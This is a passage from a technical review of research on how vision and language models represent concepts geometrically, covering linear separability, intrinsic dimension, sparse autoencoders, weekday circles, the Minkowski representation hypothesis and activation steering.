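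The researchers also plotted the activations along their first three principal components, which account for only 24% of the variance. If a plane separates a class from the others in such a plot, a hyperplane separates it in the full space too. But classes that overlap in the plot may be far apart in the other 765 dimensions, so the plot can't show that a class needs a curved boundary.

The meaning of the F1 scores depends on whether Hindupur and colleagues scored tokens or whole images, which they don't state. If they scored tokens, each token presumably inherited the label of its image, so a patch of sky above a church counted as "church". Suppose that 30% of the tokens in church images show the church, and that a latent is active on exactly those. Its precision is 1 and its recall is 0.3, so its F1 score is 0.46, although it detects churches perfectly. A latent that was active on the class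 token of every church image, and on no other tokens, would score below 0.01. Low scores would then reflect the labels more than the shape of any region. Background patches can carry information about the object, so a latent could in principle also be active on the sky in church images, but it would have to detect something other than what the patch shows.

If the scores are for whole images, they depend on a rule for combining each image's 261 activations into one answer. The simplest rule counts an image as positive if the latent is active on any of its tokens. Under that rule, a latent active on a random 1% of the tokens in other classes would wrongly flag 93% of the images in those classes. A ReLU latent could therefore get a low score even if its boundary was nearly right.

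SpaDE's perfect scores are easier to explain if the researchers scored images or a small sample of tokens. If they scored every token, a perfect latent for tench would have to be active on all 391,500 tokens from tench images, including the background, and on none of the 3.5 million others, which a latent for fins or hands could not do.

The number of latents may also have mattered. The activations have 768 dimensions, but 200 decoder vectors span at most 200 of them. Training selects the directions that most reduce reconstruction error, and these may not distinguish the classes. SpaDE has the same limit, but its prototypes can act as cluster centres, about 20 per class, which suits a test on ten mutually exclusive classes. Fel and colleagues used 160 times as many latents on the same model.

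The experiment reports no dimension for any of the ten classes, either linear or intrinsic. It is therefore evidence about separability only.

### What linear classifiers show

A supervised classifier tests separability more directly than an SAE's best latent. In Meta's published evaluations, a linear classifier on features from DINOv2-base with registers reaches about 85% accuracy on ImageNet's validation images, which span 1,000 classes. With features from the largest model of DINOv2's successor, DINOv3, accuracy is about 88%. Accuracy should be much higher for ten classes that are easy to tell apart. These classifiers use features of the whole image, such as the class token, so they don't measure how separable individual patches are.

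Even perfect accuracy in such a test wouldn't prove that each class is linearly separable from all the others. A linear classifier for multiple classes computes a score $w_j \cdot x + b_j$ for each class $j$ and chooses the class with the highest score. Suppose three classes are at −1, 0 and 1 on a line, and their scores are $-2x - 1$, $0$ and $2x - 1$. The classifier gets all three right, including the middle class, which it chooses at $x = 0$ because the scores there are −1, 0 and −1. But no single threshold separates the middle class from the other two. Such a classifier can also identify all seven clusters on the sheet of paper, including the one in the middle.

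With ten classes in 768 dimensions, this difference probably matters little. Ten centres without special alignments form a simplex, the higher-dimensional version of a triangle, with a centre at each corner. The other nine classes can surround a class only if the centres lie close to a space of fewer than nine dimensions, or if the classes spread widely around their centres. Wei and colleagues' result for the training images of another vision transformer also suggests that flat boundaries are usually enough. The low ReLU scores are therefore more likely to come from the labels, the training and the small number of latents than from curved boundaries between the classes.

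### The dimensions of attention heads

An attention layer consists of several heads that work in parallel, and each head adds its own vector to the residual stream. In *ResiDual Transformer Alignment with Spectral Decomposition*, Basile, Maiorca and colleagues (2024) directly measured the dimension of each head's outputs in large versions of several vision transformers, including DINOv2 and CLIP, a model that learns to match images with captions. Using 80,000 ImageNet images, they estimated the dimension in two ways: by counting the principal components that explain 99% of the variance, and by using TwoNN to estimate intrinsic dimension.

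In the early layers, the number of components was close to the TwoNN estimate. The number of components kept rising with depth, while the TwoNN estimate rose through the first half of the network and then fell. The strongest direction accounted for about half of a head's variance in early layers but only about 10% in late layers. Basile and colleagues found this pattern in models with very different training methods and concluded that the outputs of later heads lie on increasingly curved manifolds.

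A widening gap between the estimates can also arise without curvature. TwoNN underestimates high dimensions more than low ones, so the gap would grow even for flat data of rising dimension. That bias doesn't easily explain why the TwoNN estimate fell in the late layers, but clusters could. Suppose a head's outputs form 1,000 tight, flat, five-dimensional clusters, one for each ImageNet class, with centres spread evenly over the head's 64 dimensions. A point's nearest neighbours lie in its own cluster, so TwoNN gives about 5, while the number of components is about 64. Estimating the dimension of each class separately would distinguish this case from a curved manifold.

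Schulte and Rügamer later found that nearest-neighbour estimates for whole layers of vision transformers closely follow how widely the variance spreads. In the late heads, by contrast, the TwoNN estimate falls while the variance spreads more widely, so the estimate there probably reflects something the variance doesn't capture, whether curvature or clusters.

Basile and colleagues also found that heads differ in how many directions carry their meaning. For each head in the last four layers of a CLIP model, one algorithm chose five text descriptions to match the head's full output, and another chose five to match only its first principal component. The two sets were nearly the same for some heads but differed substantially for others, whose meaning therefore probably depended on several directions. This variation is across heads rather than concepts, and the similarity of two lists of descriptions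 is only a rough indication of dimension.

### The dimensions of position, size and other properties

Fel and colleagues measured the dimension of one concept, a patch's position in the grid, at every layer of DINOv2. They trained linear classifiers to identify the position from the patch token's activation. Up to layer 8, the classifiers recovered the exact position almost perfectly, and their weight vectors spanned many dimensions. After that, accuracy fell sharply, and by the final layers the weight vectors lay close to a plane, which suggests one direction for horizontal position and one for vertical. Averaging the activations at each position, instead of training a classifier, gave the same result.

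If the 256 positions form a grid in a plane, only some concepts about position are linearly separable. A line can divide the left half of the image from the right half or cut off a corner patch, but it can't isolate a patch in the middle, which lies inside the convex hull of the patches around it. In this model, "left" could therefore remain linearly separable through all layers, while "eighth row, eighth column" could start out linearly separable and become nonlinearly separable as the dimension falls. Fel and colleagues didn't test this, and other information in the activations may blur the grid in late layers so much that no boundary can isolate a single position.

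In *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026) measured a wider range of concepts in the final image vectors of CLIP, SigLIP (a model similar to CLIP) and DINO. They used sets of images that combine a few properties in many ways. For example, their version of the dSprites dataset has 180,000 images, one for every combination of 3 shapes, 6 sizes, 10 colours, 10 orientations and 100 positions. They averaged the vectors of all images that share a value, such as the smallest size, and counted the principal components needed to explain 95% of the variance between these averages.

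In one CLIP model, the six sizes needed one component. Ten vertical positions in MPI3D, a dataset of photographed objects, needed four, and the orientations in dSprites traced a smooth curve in two dimensions. Across the models, properties with ordered values needed at most four components, and often only one or two, while unordered categories generally needed more. Results for a dataset of rendered animals were nearly identical in several model families.

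This is direct evidence that concepts in the same vector space differ in linear dimension. Part of the difference may come from the number of values, because $n$ averages span at most $n - 1$ dimensions. The averages for the three shapes can span at most two, while those for the 68 animals could span 67. Averaging also removes all variation among images that share a value, so the count for size is the number of dimensions in which the averages for small, medium and large differ, not the number that images of small objects occupy.

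When one component explains 95% of the variance in an ordered concept such as size, each value is also unlikely to be linearly separable from the others. Medium sizes lie between small and large ones along that component, so a hyperplane can isolate them only if the sizes follow a curve with enough bend in the remaining 5% of the variance.

### The Minkowski representation hypothesis

Fel and colleagues propose a general account of how concepts share the activation space, the Minkowski representation hypothesis. The Minkowski sum of two sets consists of all points that one can make by adding a point of one set to a point of the other. A horizontal segment and a vertical one, for example, add up to a rectangle. According to the hypothesis, the activations in a layer form a Minkowski sum of convex polytopes, which are flat-sided regions such as triangles and cubes. The corners of the polytopes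 are prototypes, which the researchers call archetypes. Each activation has the form

$$x = \sum_{i \in S}\sum_j z_{ij}\,a_{ij}, \qquad z_{ij} \ge 0, \qquad \sum_j z_{ij} = 1,$$

where $a_{ij}$ is archetype $j$ of polytope $i$, and $S$ contains the few polytopes that are in use. A patch showing a rabbit might be close to the "rabbit" corner of a polytope of animals and the "brown" corner of a polytope of colours, and halfway between "left" and "centre" in a polytope of positions. Its activation is the sum of these three points.

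Attention makes this plausible. A head computes positive weights that add up to 1 and uses them to average vectors from the tokens, so its output lies in the convex hull of those vectors. The layer then applies a linear map to each head's output and adds up the results. But the vectors that a head averages depend on the image, so this argument gives each image its own polytopes, whereas the hypothesis requires archetypes that all images share. The MLPs also add vectors that needn't be averages of a few fixed points. Fel and colleagues also cite DINOv2's training, which compares images with sets of 128,000 learned prototypes and does favour shared archetypes.

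They present three experimental results, which they call preliminary. In one, the straight line between two tokens soon leaves the region where real tokens lie, while a path through neighbouring tokens stays close to it. They count this as support for the hypothesis, but a Minkowski sum of convex sets is convex, so it contains the straight line between any two of its points. The result fits the hypothesis only if real tokens fill a small part of the sum, or if different tokens use different polytopes. The path through neighbouring tokens stays close to real tokens by construction.

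They also reconstructed the tokens of each image as mixtures of archetypes fitted to that image. With only about ten archetypes, the error was as low as their SAE's, even though mixtures are much more restricted than SAE codes. However, ten points span at most nine dimensions, so nine principal components fitted to the same image would always do at least as well. The SAE also had to use the same latents for all images. The result shows that the tokens of one image lie close to a low-dimensional flat space, but it gives little reason to think that this space contains a polytope with meaningful corners.

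Finally, the archetypes fell into groups that tended to occur together, as one would expect if they belonged to separate polytopes. But the researchers found these groups with a clustering algorithm, which can produce apparent groups even in random data. The archetypes need to be compared with shuffled data, as the researchers did with the SAE's latents in another analysis.

If the hypothesis is correct, one flat boundary should be enough to separate a concept near a corner, while a mixture should often need several. Suppose the polytope of colours is a triangle with corners for brown, white and black. One line separates everything that is mostly brown from the rest, but enclosing an even mixture of the three colours takes three lines. The other polytopes leave the "mostly brown" boundary intact if they vary in directions independent of the triangle's, but can destroy it if they share its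 directions, just as two features on one line can make each other inseparable.

The hypothesis also makes it likely that dimension varies between concepts, because a polytope with $m$ archetypes has at most $m - 1$ dimensions, and there is no reason to expect every polytope to have the same number of archetypes. A polytope is flat, so its intrinsic dimension equals its linear dimension. The curve of orientations in dSprites is consistent with the hypothesis only if the activations lie in a thin strip of their polytope instead of filling it.

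These predictions about dimension are hard to test because, as Fel and colleagues show, a layer's activations generally don't determine which polytopes produced them. For example, a regular hexagon is the Minkowski sum of three segments, but also of two triangles that point in opposite directions. The same activations could come from three one-dimensional concepts or from two two-dimensional ones. The researchers suggest using attention weights and earlier layers to determine which.

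### The case for linear structure

Uselis and colleagues argue for linear structure by asking which geometry a model needs for linear classifiers to handle new combinations of familiar concepts. For example, a classifier that has learned to recognise people and cats from photographs of cats sitting on people should also work on a photograph of a person on a cat.

Their theorem is about $k$ concepts with two values each, and about linear classifiers trained by gradient descent on the logistic loss. It assumes that classifiers trained on any permitted subset of the combinations classify all combinations correctly, and that they all give the same probabilities. The vector for a combination $c$ then has the form

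$$z_c = \sum_{i=1}^{k} u_{i,c_i}, \qquad (u_{i,1} - u_{i,0}) \cdot (u_{j,1} - u_{j,0}) = 0 \ \text{ for } i \ne j.$$

Each concept adds its own vector, and changes in different concepts are perpendicular. The theorem holds if the permitted subsets are all those with one more than half of the combinations, or if they each consist of one starting combination and the $k$ combinations that differ from it in a single concept. With six concepts, each subset has 33 of the 64 combinations in the first case and 7 in the second.

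The proof uses the fact that gradient descent on separable data approaches the boundary with the widest margin. If all permitted subsets give the same probabilities, every training point must lie exactly on the margin. Changing one concept then can't affect the score for another, so each change shifts the vector by a fixed amount along the weight vector of that concept's classifier, and the shifts for different concepts are perpendicular. Uselis and colleagues show that without the assumption of equal probabilities, linear classifiers can be right about every combination even though the vectors don't add up in this way.

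The theorem allows nonlinearly separable concepts when a concept has more than two values. Uselis and colleagues prove that $k$ concepts need at least $k$ dimensions, regardless of how many values each concept has. The bound can be this low because they count a classifier as correct if the right value gets the highest score. Twenty sizes can then lie on a single line, where only the smallest and the largest are each linearly separable from all the others.

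Trained models only partly fit the additive form. For each model, the researchers estimated one vector per concept value and measured how much of the variance sums of these vectors explain. They considered only the directions that linear probes use and rescaled them to equal variance, which keeps one dominant concept from inflating the result. The sums explained 40–60% of the variance, compared with 12–42% for random baselines. In one of the researchers' illustrations, the vectors encode only one of two concepts, and the rescaling lowers the explained share from 99% to 56%. A model can therefore depart seriously from the additive form even when the sums explain about half of the variance.

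The results are similar for how close to perpendicular the concepts' directions are. In the trained model, the average absolute cosine between directions was about 0.54 within a concept and 0.1 between concepts. The average between concepts was 0.32 in an untrained model, so the trained model's concepts were closer to perpendicular. They still overlap more than random directions in 768 dimensions, which would average about 0.03.

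Uselis and colleagues trained linear probes on 10% of the combinations and tested them on others. On all three main datasets, the probes were more accurate for models that came closer to the additive form, as measured by the share of variance it explained. This agrees with the theory, but the explained share depends on the same probes' directions, so poor probes could lower both the share and the accuracy.

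### The same concept in different kinds of pictures

Each of these datasets has a single visual style, so the tests don't show whether a concept keeps its direction when the pictures look completely different. Sonthalia and colleagues tested this for ten changes, including the step from two to three. For cleanliness, they compared carpets, kitchens, pools and rooms. The table shows how often, in percent, a direction did better than a random baseline across their 46 models.

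| Change | Within one kind of picture | Between kinds of picture |
|---|---|---|
| Dry to wet | 97.8 | 18.3 |
| Two to three | 100 | 46.9 |
| Clean to dirty | 99.5 | 51.8 |
| Foggy to sunny | 99.6 | 85.5 |
| Young to old | 100 | 94.6 |
| Dog to horse | 100 | 99.3 |
| All ten changes | 99.1 | 52.2 |

Sonthalia and colleagues suggest that the results depend on whether the visual cues stay the same. A horse has a similar outline in a photograph and a sketch, and age shows as wrinkles on both faces and hands, but the number three looks entirely different as a digit than as a group of spheres. These findings are compatible with those of Uselis and colleagues, since a model can come close to the additive form within each kind of picture and still use different directions for different kinds.

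The kind of training also matters. For the step from two to three, a vision transformer trained on labelled images beat the baseline in 4 of the 12 comparisons between kinds of picture, while a CLIP model beat it in all 12. But beating the baseline doesn't require much agreement, since in the CLIP model the direction from pictures of fingers was nearly perpendicular to the steps in pictures of dots, with an average cosine of 0.08. For all ten changes, models with more consistent directions within one kind of picture also tended to have more consistent directions between kinds.

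The researchers also used the direction from one kind of picture to classify another, which worked better in models whose directions agreed more. For each new kind of picture, they moved the threshold to the midpoint of the new images, estimated from five labelled images per value. This adjustment matters for separability because a shared direction doesn't guarantee a shared boundary. If dots and digits sit at different places along that direction, a single threshold may not separate all the twos from all the threes, as with two features that share one line. Testing whether "three" is linearly separable across all kinds of picture would require one probe with one threshold for all of them.

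## Large language models

The days of the week and the months of the year are the best-studied curved concepts in language models, partly because their order is well known. Engels, Michaud and colleagues found in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) that both are arranged in circles in GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B. They then tested whether models use the circles to answer questions about the calendar.

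### How the circles were found

Because a strong sparsity penalty discourages using two latents for every point of a two-dimensional feature, an SAE tends to learn many latents for the feature, with decoder vectors that point in similar directions. Engels and colleagues therefore grouped the decoder vectors of trained SAEs by cosine similarity. They then reconstructed the activations from each group's latents alone and examined the principal components of the reconstructions.

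Two unrelated one-dimensional features also fill a plane when plotted together, so the researchers needed a criterion for a genuinely two-dimensional feature. They call a feature reducible if some rotation splits it into two parts that are statistically independent or never active together. Latitude and longitude might be independent in this sense, and dog breeds that each have their own axis might never be active together. A ring of weekdays doesn't split either way. Its two coordinates aren't independent, because a day's horizontal position leaves at most two options for its vertical position, and they are often active together, because most days have nonzero values on both axes.

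Real features meet such definitions only approximately, so the researchers scored each group on how close it came to splitting. Among 1,000 groups in GPT-2, those for weekdays, months and years of the twentieth century ranked 9th, 28th and 15th. The researchers had already found these three by eye, and they couldn't explain why they found so few other groups they could interpret.

The ring is good evidence of a linear dimension above one, because no single direction specifies the day. It is not evidence of nonlinear separability, because a line can separate any one day on a circle from the others unless the strength of the representation varies too much. In the reconstructed activations, the first principal component tracks this strength, and the ring's radius grows with it, so the whole shape resembles a cone.

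Varying strength does not prevent linear separation when the days lie on a cone. For example, Tuesday could lie at $r(1, 0, 1)$ and its two neighbours at $r(0.62, \pm 0.78, 1)$, where $r$ is the strength and the third coordinate tracks it. Then $x - 0.8z$ is $0.2r$ for Tuesday and about $-0.18r$ or lower for every other day. The plane $x = 0.8z$ therefore separates Tuesday from the other days at every strength, although noise could blur the boundary near the cone's tip.

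### Whether models use them

Engels and colleagues gave three models 49 weekday problems, such as "Two days from Monday is", and 144 similar month problems. Llama 3 8B solved 29 of the weekday problems and 143 of the month problems, and Mistral 7B solved 31 and 125. GPT-2 also has the circles but solved only 8 and 10, about as many as expected from guessing, so a model can represent a concept in a circle without being able to calculate with it.

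For Llama and Mistral, the researchers intervened on the activation of the token that names the day or month. They fitted a linear map from the activation's first five principal components to a circle, with each day at its own angle. They then moved the activation to the angle of a different day and replaced everything outside the plane with its average over all prompts. In early layers, this shifted the answer almost as strongly as replacing the whole activation with one from a prompt about the other day, especially for weekdays. The effect faded around layers 15 to 17 because the models had by then copied the day to the final token.

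The principal components show the ring without any fitting, which matters because fitting a map to seven known angles could impose a ring on activations that have none. The plane from the SAE groups also worked in Mistral, though at layer 8, where the researchers had found it, it was slightly less effective than the fitted plane. At layer 6, it still changed the answers strongly, while the plane fitted at layer 8 had almost no effect.

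Lee and colleagues distinguish forming a representation from using it. A successful probe shows that the activations carry some information, but only an intervention can show that later layers respond to it. Even this intervention does not show how the models calculate. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) cites work by Feucht and colleagues in which Llama uses ordinary base-10 addition for cyclic concepts. Later layers may use the plane to identify the day without the model ever rotating anything around the circle.

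### Seven days or a continuous ring

Engels and colleagues noticed that "very early on Monday" lies slightly towards Sunday in Mistral's ring, and "very late on Monday" slightly towards Tuesday. They took this as a sign that the ring represents time continuously. In October 2026, Gupta and colleagues tested the idea, mainly on Llama-3.1-8B, and concluded that the seven days of the week behave like separate states.

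At layer 2, the researchers drew a smooth closed curve through the average activations of the seven days of the week and moved along it at constant speed. The model's output hardly changed near each day and changed quickly between days. Small disturbances also had the least effect at the seven days and along the rays that run outwards through them, which the researchers call spokes.

About 99.8% of the variation between clock hours was outside the weekday plane. Within the plane, the hour moved a day by at most 6.3 degrees, about as far as phrases such as "very rainy" did, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Shifting an activation halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted hour by about a minute at most. A shift of equal length along the time direction outside the plane changed it by one to two hours. Gupta and colleagues had reproduced the small shifts that Engels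 and colleagues saw, but only the intervention showed that the model doesn't use them to predict the hour.

Sentences expressing uncertainty about the day didn't produce activations in the gaps between days either. With sentences such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", activations moved inwards along one day's spoke as the odds became more even. If this is right, a count of one intrinsic dimension for the ring would be correct, but because the distance from the centre varies continuously, not because the angle does.

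The experiment with ordinary text gives more direct evidence about linearity. In about 33,000 web excerpts that end in a weekday, activations for the same day had a typical spread of 0.65 ring radii, while neighbouring days were only 0.90 ring radii apart, so no line in this plane is likely to separate Tuesday from the other days across all contexts. The researchers then replaced the last word of each excerpt with each of the other days. The preceding text mostly shifted the activations for all seven days together, and subtracting this common shift reduced the spread to 0.23 ring radii.

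Replacing Monday with Tuesday therefore adds roughly the same vector in most contexts, which is the addition condition of the linear representation hypothesis. Context shifts the whole ring of days, which preserves the differences between days but makes them overlap within the plane. A probe that uses all dimensions may still separate the days if other coordinates encode how far the ring has shifted.

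The evidence for discrete states is limited. The sensitivity pattern came partly from the scores for the weekday names themselves, although a weaker pattern remained when those scores were excluded. Steps are also least surprising in a concept with only seven values, such as weekdays. Gupta and colleagues leave continuous concepts such as colour to future work.

### Colours, years and temperatures in Llama

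*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* plots the leading principal components of Llama-3.1-8B's activations for several such concepts. The activations were recorded at layer 19, on the last token of each prompt. The prompts included "The date is" followed by a year, and sentences giving the temperature outside in degrees Fahrenheit.

| Concept | Arrangement | Number of prompts |
|---|---|---|
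| Colours | paraboloid, or bowl | about 900 |
| Years | helix | 199 |
| Days | circle | 420 |
| Places | branching tree | about 4,000 |
| Temperature | line | 150 |
| Age | line | 99 |

A shape called a "line" here may be curved. A helix and a bowl need one more dimension than a circle, so the table suggests that linear dimension varies between concepts in one layer. But these shapes only describe how the plots look and are not estimates of dimension, and the prompts differ in number and wording.

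Curvature can make a concept easier or harder to separate with a flat boundary. No single threshold can isolate a middle range such as "warm" on a straight line of temperatures, but on the curve $(t, t^2)$, the line $y = 5x - 6$ separates the points with $t$ between 2 and 3 from the rest. A helix can make separation harder. On a perfect helix $(\cos t, \sin t, t)$, every point is halfway between the points one turn earlier and one turn later. If the years make more than two turns, those in the middle lie in the convex hull of the others, so no plane in this three-dimensional space can isolate them. The real helix is irregular and the activation has thousands of other dimensions, so a hyperplane might still isolate them.

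The researchers also steered the model along these arrangements. They sorted each concept's activations into 5 to 10 groups by value, averaged each group, and moved an activation in small steps from one average to the next. For temperature, they tracked how likely the model was to predict words such as "freezing", "chilly", "warm" and "burning" next. These probabilities changed smoothly and in a predictable order.

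This shows that position along the arrangement affects the output, but it doesn't show that the bend matters. The path ran straight from each average to the next, and the experiment didn't compare it with a single straight line from the coldest average to the hottest. If that line had worked equally well, one direction would have been enough for steering.

The smooth changes between Wednesday and Thursday are also hard to interpret because Gupta and colleagues found that steering was smooth near the output but step-like from layer 2, and they didn't test layer 19. Intermediate temperatures are less problematic because 61 degrees is meaningful, while a point between Wednesday and Thursday may not be.

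### How SAEs divide up these concepts

The researchers trained five types of SAE on the same layer, with 32,768 or 65,536 latents, and analysed the SAEs that explained more than 85% of the variance. For each concept, they added latents one at a time, always choosing the one that explained the most remaining variance. The explained variance kept growing well after the number of latents passed the concept's linear dimension, and then levelled off. This is dilution, the pattern from the synthetic experiments in which many overlapping latents share one concept.

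Some of the latents that respond to years were active every ten years, following the last digit, and others followed the decade. Each has a sensible interpretation, but someone who inspects them one by one would not see that the years form a helix.

Decoder vectors matched only weakly from one SAE to another, but the SAEs' activity on the points of a single concept matched strongly. Hindupur and colleagues designed SpaDE for curved boundaries and varying dimension. Its flexible receptive fields came with a large loss of accuracy on a language model of this size, where it explained only about 62% of the variance.

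The results may also explain why Engels and colleagues found so few multi-dimensional features. In a small test with three latents each for colours, days and temperature, the cosine similarity of decoder vectors did not sort the latents by concept. Latents that cover distant parts of a concept can point in very different directions. Measures of which latents are active together sorted them much better. One of these measures, applied without labels, revealed groups of latents for temperature, colours and political bias, and an unexpected group for degrees of uncertainty in scientific text.

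### Local dimension across the vocabulary

The researchers who ran the Llama experiments acknowledge that they call these shapes "manifolds" partly in the hope that the term fits. *Token Embeddings Violate the Manifold Hypothesis* (Robinson, Dey and Chiang, 2025) tested the corresponding assumption for token embeddings, the vectors that a model looks up before it processes any context. If all embeddings lay on one smooth manifold, the dimension would be the same around every token.

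For each token, they counted how many others lie within distance $r$ and plotted the logarithm of the count against the logarithm of $r$. The slope estimates the local dimension. On a gently curved manifold without edges, the slope stays constant up to a certain radius, so a statistically significant change in slope is evidence against the manifold hypothesis.

A second test allows for structure at two scales. For example, the slope for a long, narrow strip falls from 2 to 1 as the distance grows. Robinson and colleagues call structures of this kind fiber bundles, and they reject the hypothesis that the data has such a structure only if the slope rises with distance.

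| Model | Tokens | Manifold rejected | Fiber bundle rejected | Middle half of dimension estimates at larger radii |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 50,257 | 68 | 19 | 8 to 32 |
| Llemma 7B | 32,016 | 33 | 1 | 8 to 14 |
| Mistral 7B | 32,016 | 40 | 3 | 5 to 9 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 50,254 | 54 | 0 | 2 to 145 |

Only about one token in a thousand produced a rejection. At the tests' significance threshold of 0.001, chance alone would produce about 50 rejections in GPT-2 without a correction for the number of tokens. Robinson and colleagues report that their p-values account for multiple testing. Even if they didn't, multiplying the smallest p-value in each model by the number of tokens would give less than 0.01, so each model very probably has some irregular tokens.

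The local dimensions vary widely, and not just because of a few tokens. This is evidence against a single manifold, although an estimate from one token's neighbourhood is rough. Estimates at small radii are less credible. For at least half of Llemma's tokens, they equal 4,096, the full width of the embedding, probably because these tokens have too few close neighbours.

The researchers also chose the range of radii by inspecting plots for a sample of tokens. If the true range is shorter, a manifold with strong curvature could still fit the data. Since a vocabulary is finite, its strict mathematical dimension is zero, so the slopes describe how tokens spread out at particular distances.

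A mixture of pieces with different dimensions would fit these results. In *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers*, Bernas, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) respond by allowing for such a mixture, assuming only that each small neighbourhood lies near one or a few manifolds. But a token isn't a concept, and its embedding may differ greatly from its activations in later layers. The tests therefore support varying dimension in general but don't show that, for example, nouns and verbs differ in dimension.

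### The case for linear directions

Linear probes can easily read many properties of text. Lee and colleagues list results from several families of models for film review sentiment, the latitude and longitude of places, the release dates of books, political leaning and truthfulness. For pairs that often occur together in training data, such as countries and capitals, a linear function could predict one member's activation from the other's, but researchers found no such function for rarer pairs, such as companies and chief executives.

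The circles are also compatible with linear directions. The angle $\theta$ of a weekday isn't a linear function of the activation, but $\cos\theta$ and $\sin\theta$ can be, and together they specify the day. Engels and colleagues used a linear map for their intervention and agree that the circles are linear in the sense of lying in a small flat subspace. They object only to the claim that every feature is one-dimensional. Similarly, linear probes can recover latitude and longitude even if places form a branching tree.

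This reply works as long as the subspace containing the concept is small. Principal component analysis can find a helix in three dimensions, but a curve that winds through hundreds of dimensions would span a space too large to interpret with linear tools. A successful probe doesn't show which case applies, because it doesn't measure the concept's linear dimension.

Lee and colleagues list truthfulness and refusal among the linear representations, while *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* cites Wollschläger and colleagues (2025) on refusal as evidence that some representations have several dimensions. The two reports are compatible, because a linear probe for a yes-or-no label returns one direction however many dimensions the concept has. Suppose a concept is present at (1, 0) and (0, 1) and absent at (0, 0). The direction (1, 1) separates the two cases, although neither (1,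 0) nor (0, 1) lies along it.

### Separability during reasoning

A flat boundary can also change while a model works through a problem. Chun and colleagues studied Ministral 3 8B, which correctly answered 99% of their nested true-or-false problems when it wrote out the steps and 59% when it had to answer immediately. After the peak described earlier, manifold capacity for a step's result fell almost to a random baseline, but linear probes for that result stayed above 90% accuracy during the next two steps.

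When the difference between true and false becomes small relative to other variation, capacity falls because it depends on random directions, but training a probe can still find one good direction among thousands of dimensions. Chun and colleagues describe the information as still present in the model but no longer ready for use.

In a second task, the model read a paragraph about an applicant's age, income and savings and decided step by step whether the applicant met a list of criteria. Capacity rose and fell as it had on the symbolic logic problems. On the logic problems, the same pattern also appeared in Qwen2.5-14B. It appeared less reliably in gpt-oss-20b because that model made more mistakes.

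The second peak, when a later step needs an old result, may occur because the model is about to write that result again. To test this, Chun and colleagues had the model mask the written calculation with asterisks. The second peak remained, so copying a word can't fully explain it. But the masking changed the text, not the activations, so it doesn't show that the model needs high capacity at that moment.

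The boundaries for a step's two inputs each kept much the same direction from step to step. The direction of the boundary for the step's own result changed between steps, and also between the moment the model computed the result and the moment it used it again. Each result may therefore have a flat boundary when it matters, but "this step is true" has no single direction across the whole calculation, so a probe fitted to one step could fail on the next.

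The dimension hardly changed throughout, with both TwoNN and the participation ratio staying near 10. Chun and colleagues suggest that the model keeps the dimension low by making only a few results easily separable at a time. The two estimates also agree closely, which gives little sign of strong curvature.

### Dimension and steering

If a concept's dimension matters for controlling a model, it should help predict where steering works. Bhattarai and Alhanai tested this in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (September 2026), using six models and 38 datasets about personality traits, truthfulness and safety. Each dataset pairs answers that show a trait with answers that don't. The steering vector $\mu$ is the average difference between the activations for the two kinds of answers. Steerability is how quickly the model's preference for the trait grows as larger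 multiples of $\mu$ are added.

The researchers correlated steerability with several properties of the activations. The best predictor was a signal-to-noise ratio, the squared length of $\mu$ divided by the total variance within the two sets of activations. The dimension in the last row is the TwoNN estimate for the individual differences between paired activations.

| Property | Correlation in each model | Correlation after controlling for layer |
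|---|---|---|
| Signal-to-noise ratio | 0.69 to 0.82 | 0.74 |
| Alignment of individual differences with $\mu$ | 0.63 to 0.82 | 0.68 |
| Manifold capacity | 0.47 to 0.76 | 0.60 |
| Intrinsic dimension of the differences | 0.16 to 0.39 | 0.07 |

The correlation with dimension was positive for the truthfulness and safety datasets and negative for the personality datasets. Bhattarai and Alhanai think it mostly reflects differences between layers.

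The way TwoNN works offers a simpler explanation for the weak result. Each difference vector is $\mu$ plus a deviation. When two of these vectors are subtracted, $\mu$ cancels, so the distance between them depends only on their deviations. The size of the signal $\mu$ therefore doesn't affect the estimate. The size of the noise doesn't affect it either, because TwoNN uses ratios of distances, which stay the same when all deviations are scaled equally. Since TwoNN measures the dimension of the deviations rather than of the concept, its failure to predict steerability doesn't show that a concept's dimension is irrelevant.

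All these results are correlations, and the study covers only steering with a single average vector. The weekday ring shows how such a vector can fail. Moving each day one day forward takes seven different steps around the circle. Together they return to the starting point, so their average is zero and there is no steering vector for "one day later". Engels and colleagues could still change the day because they set its position in the plane instead of adding the same vector to every activation.
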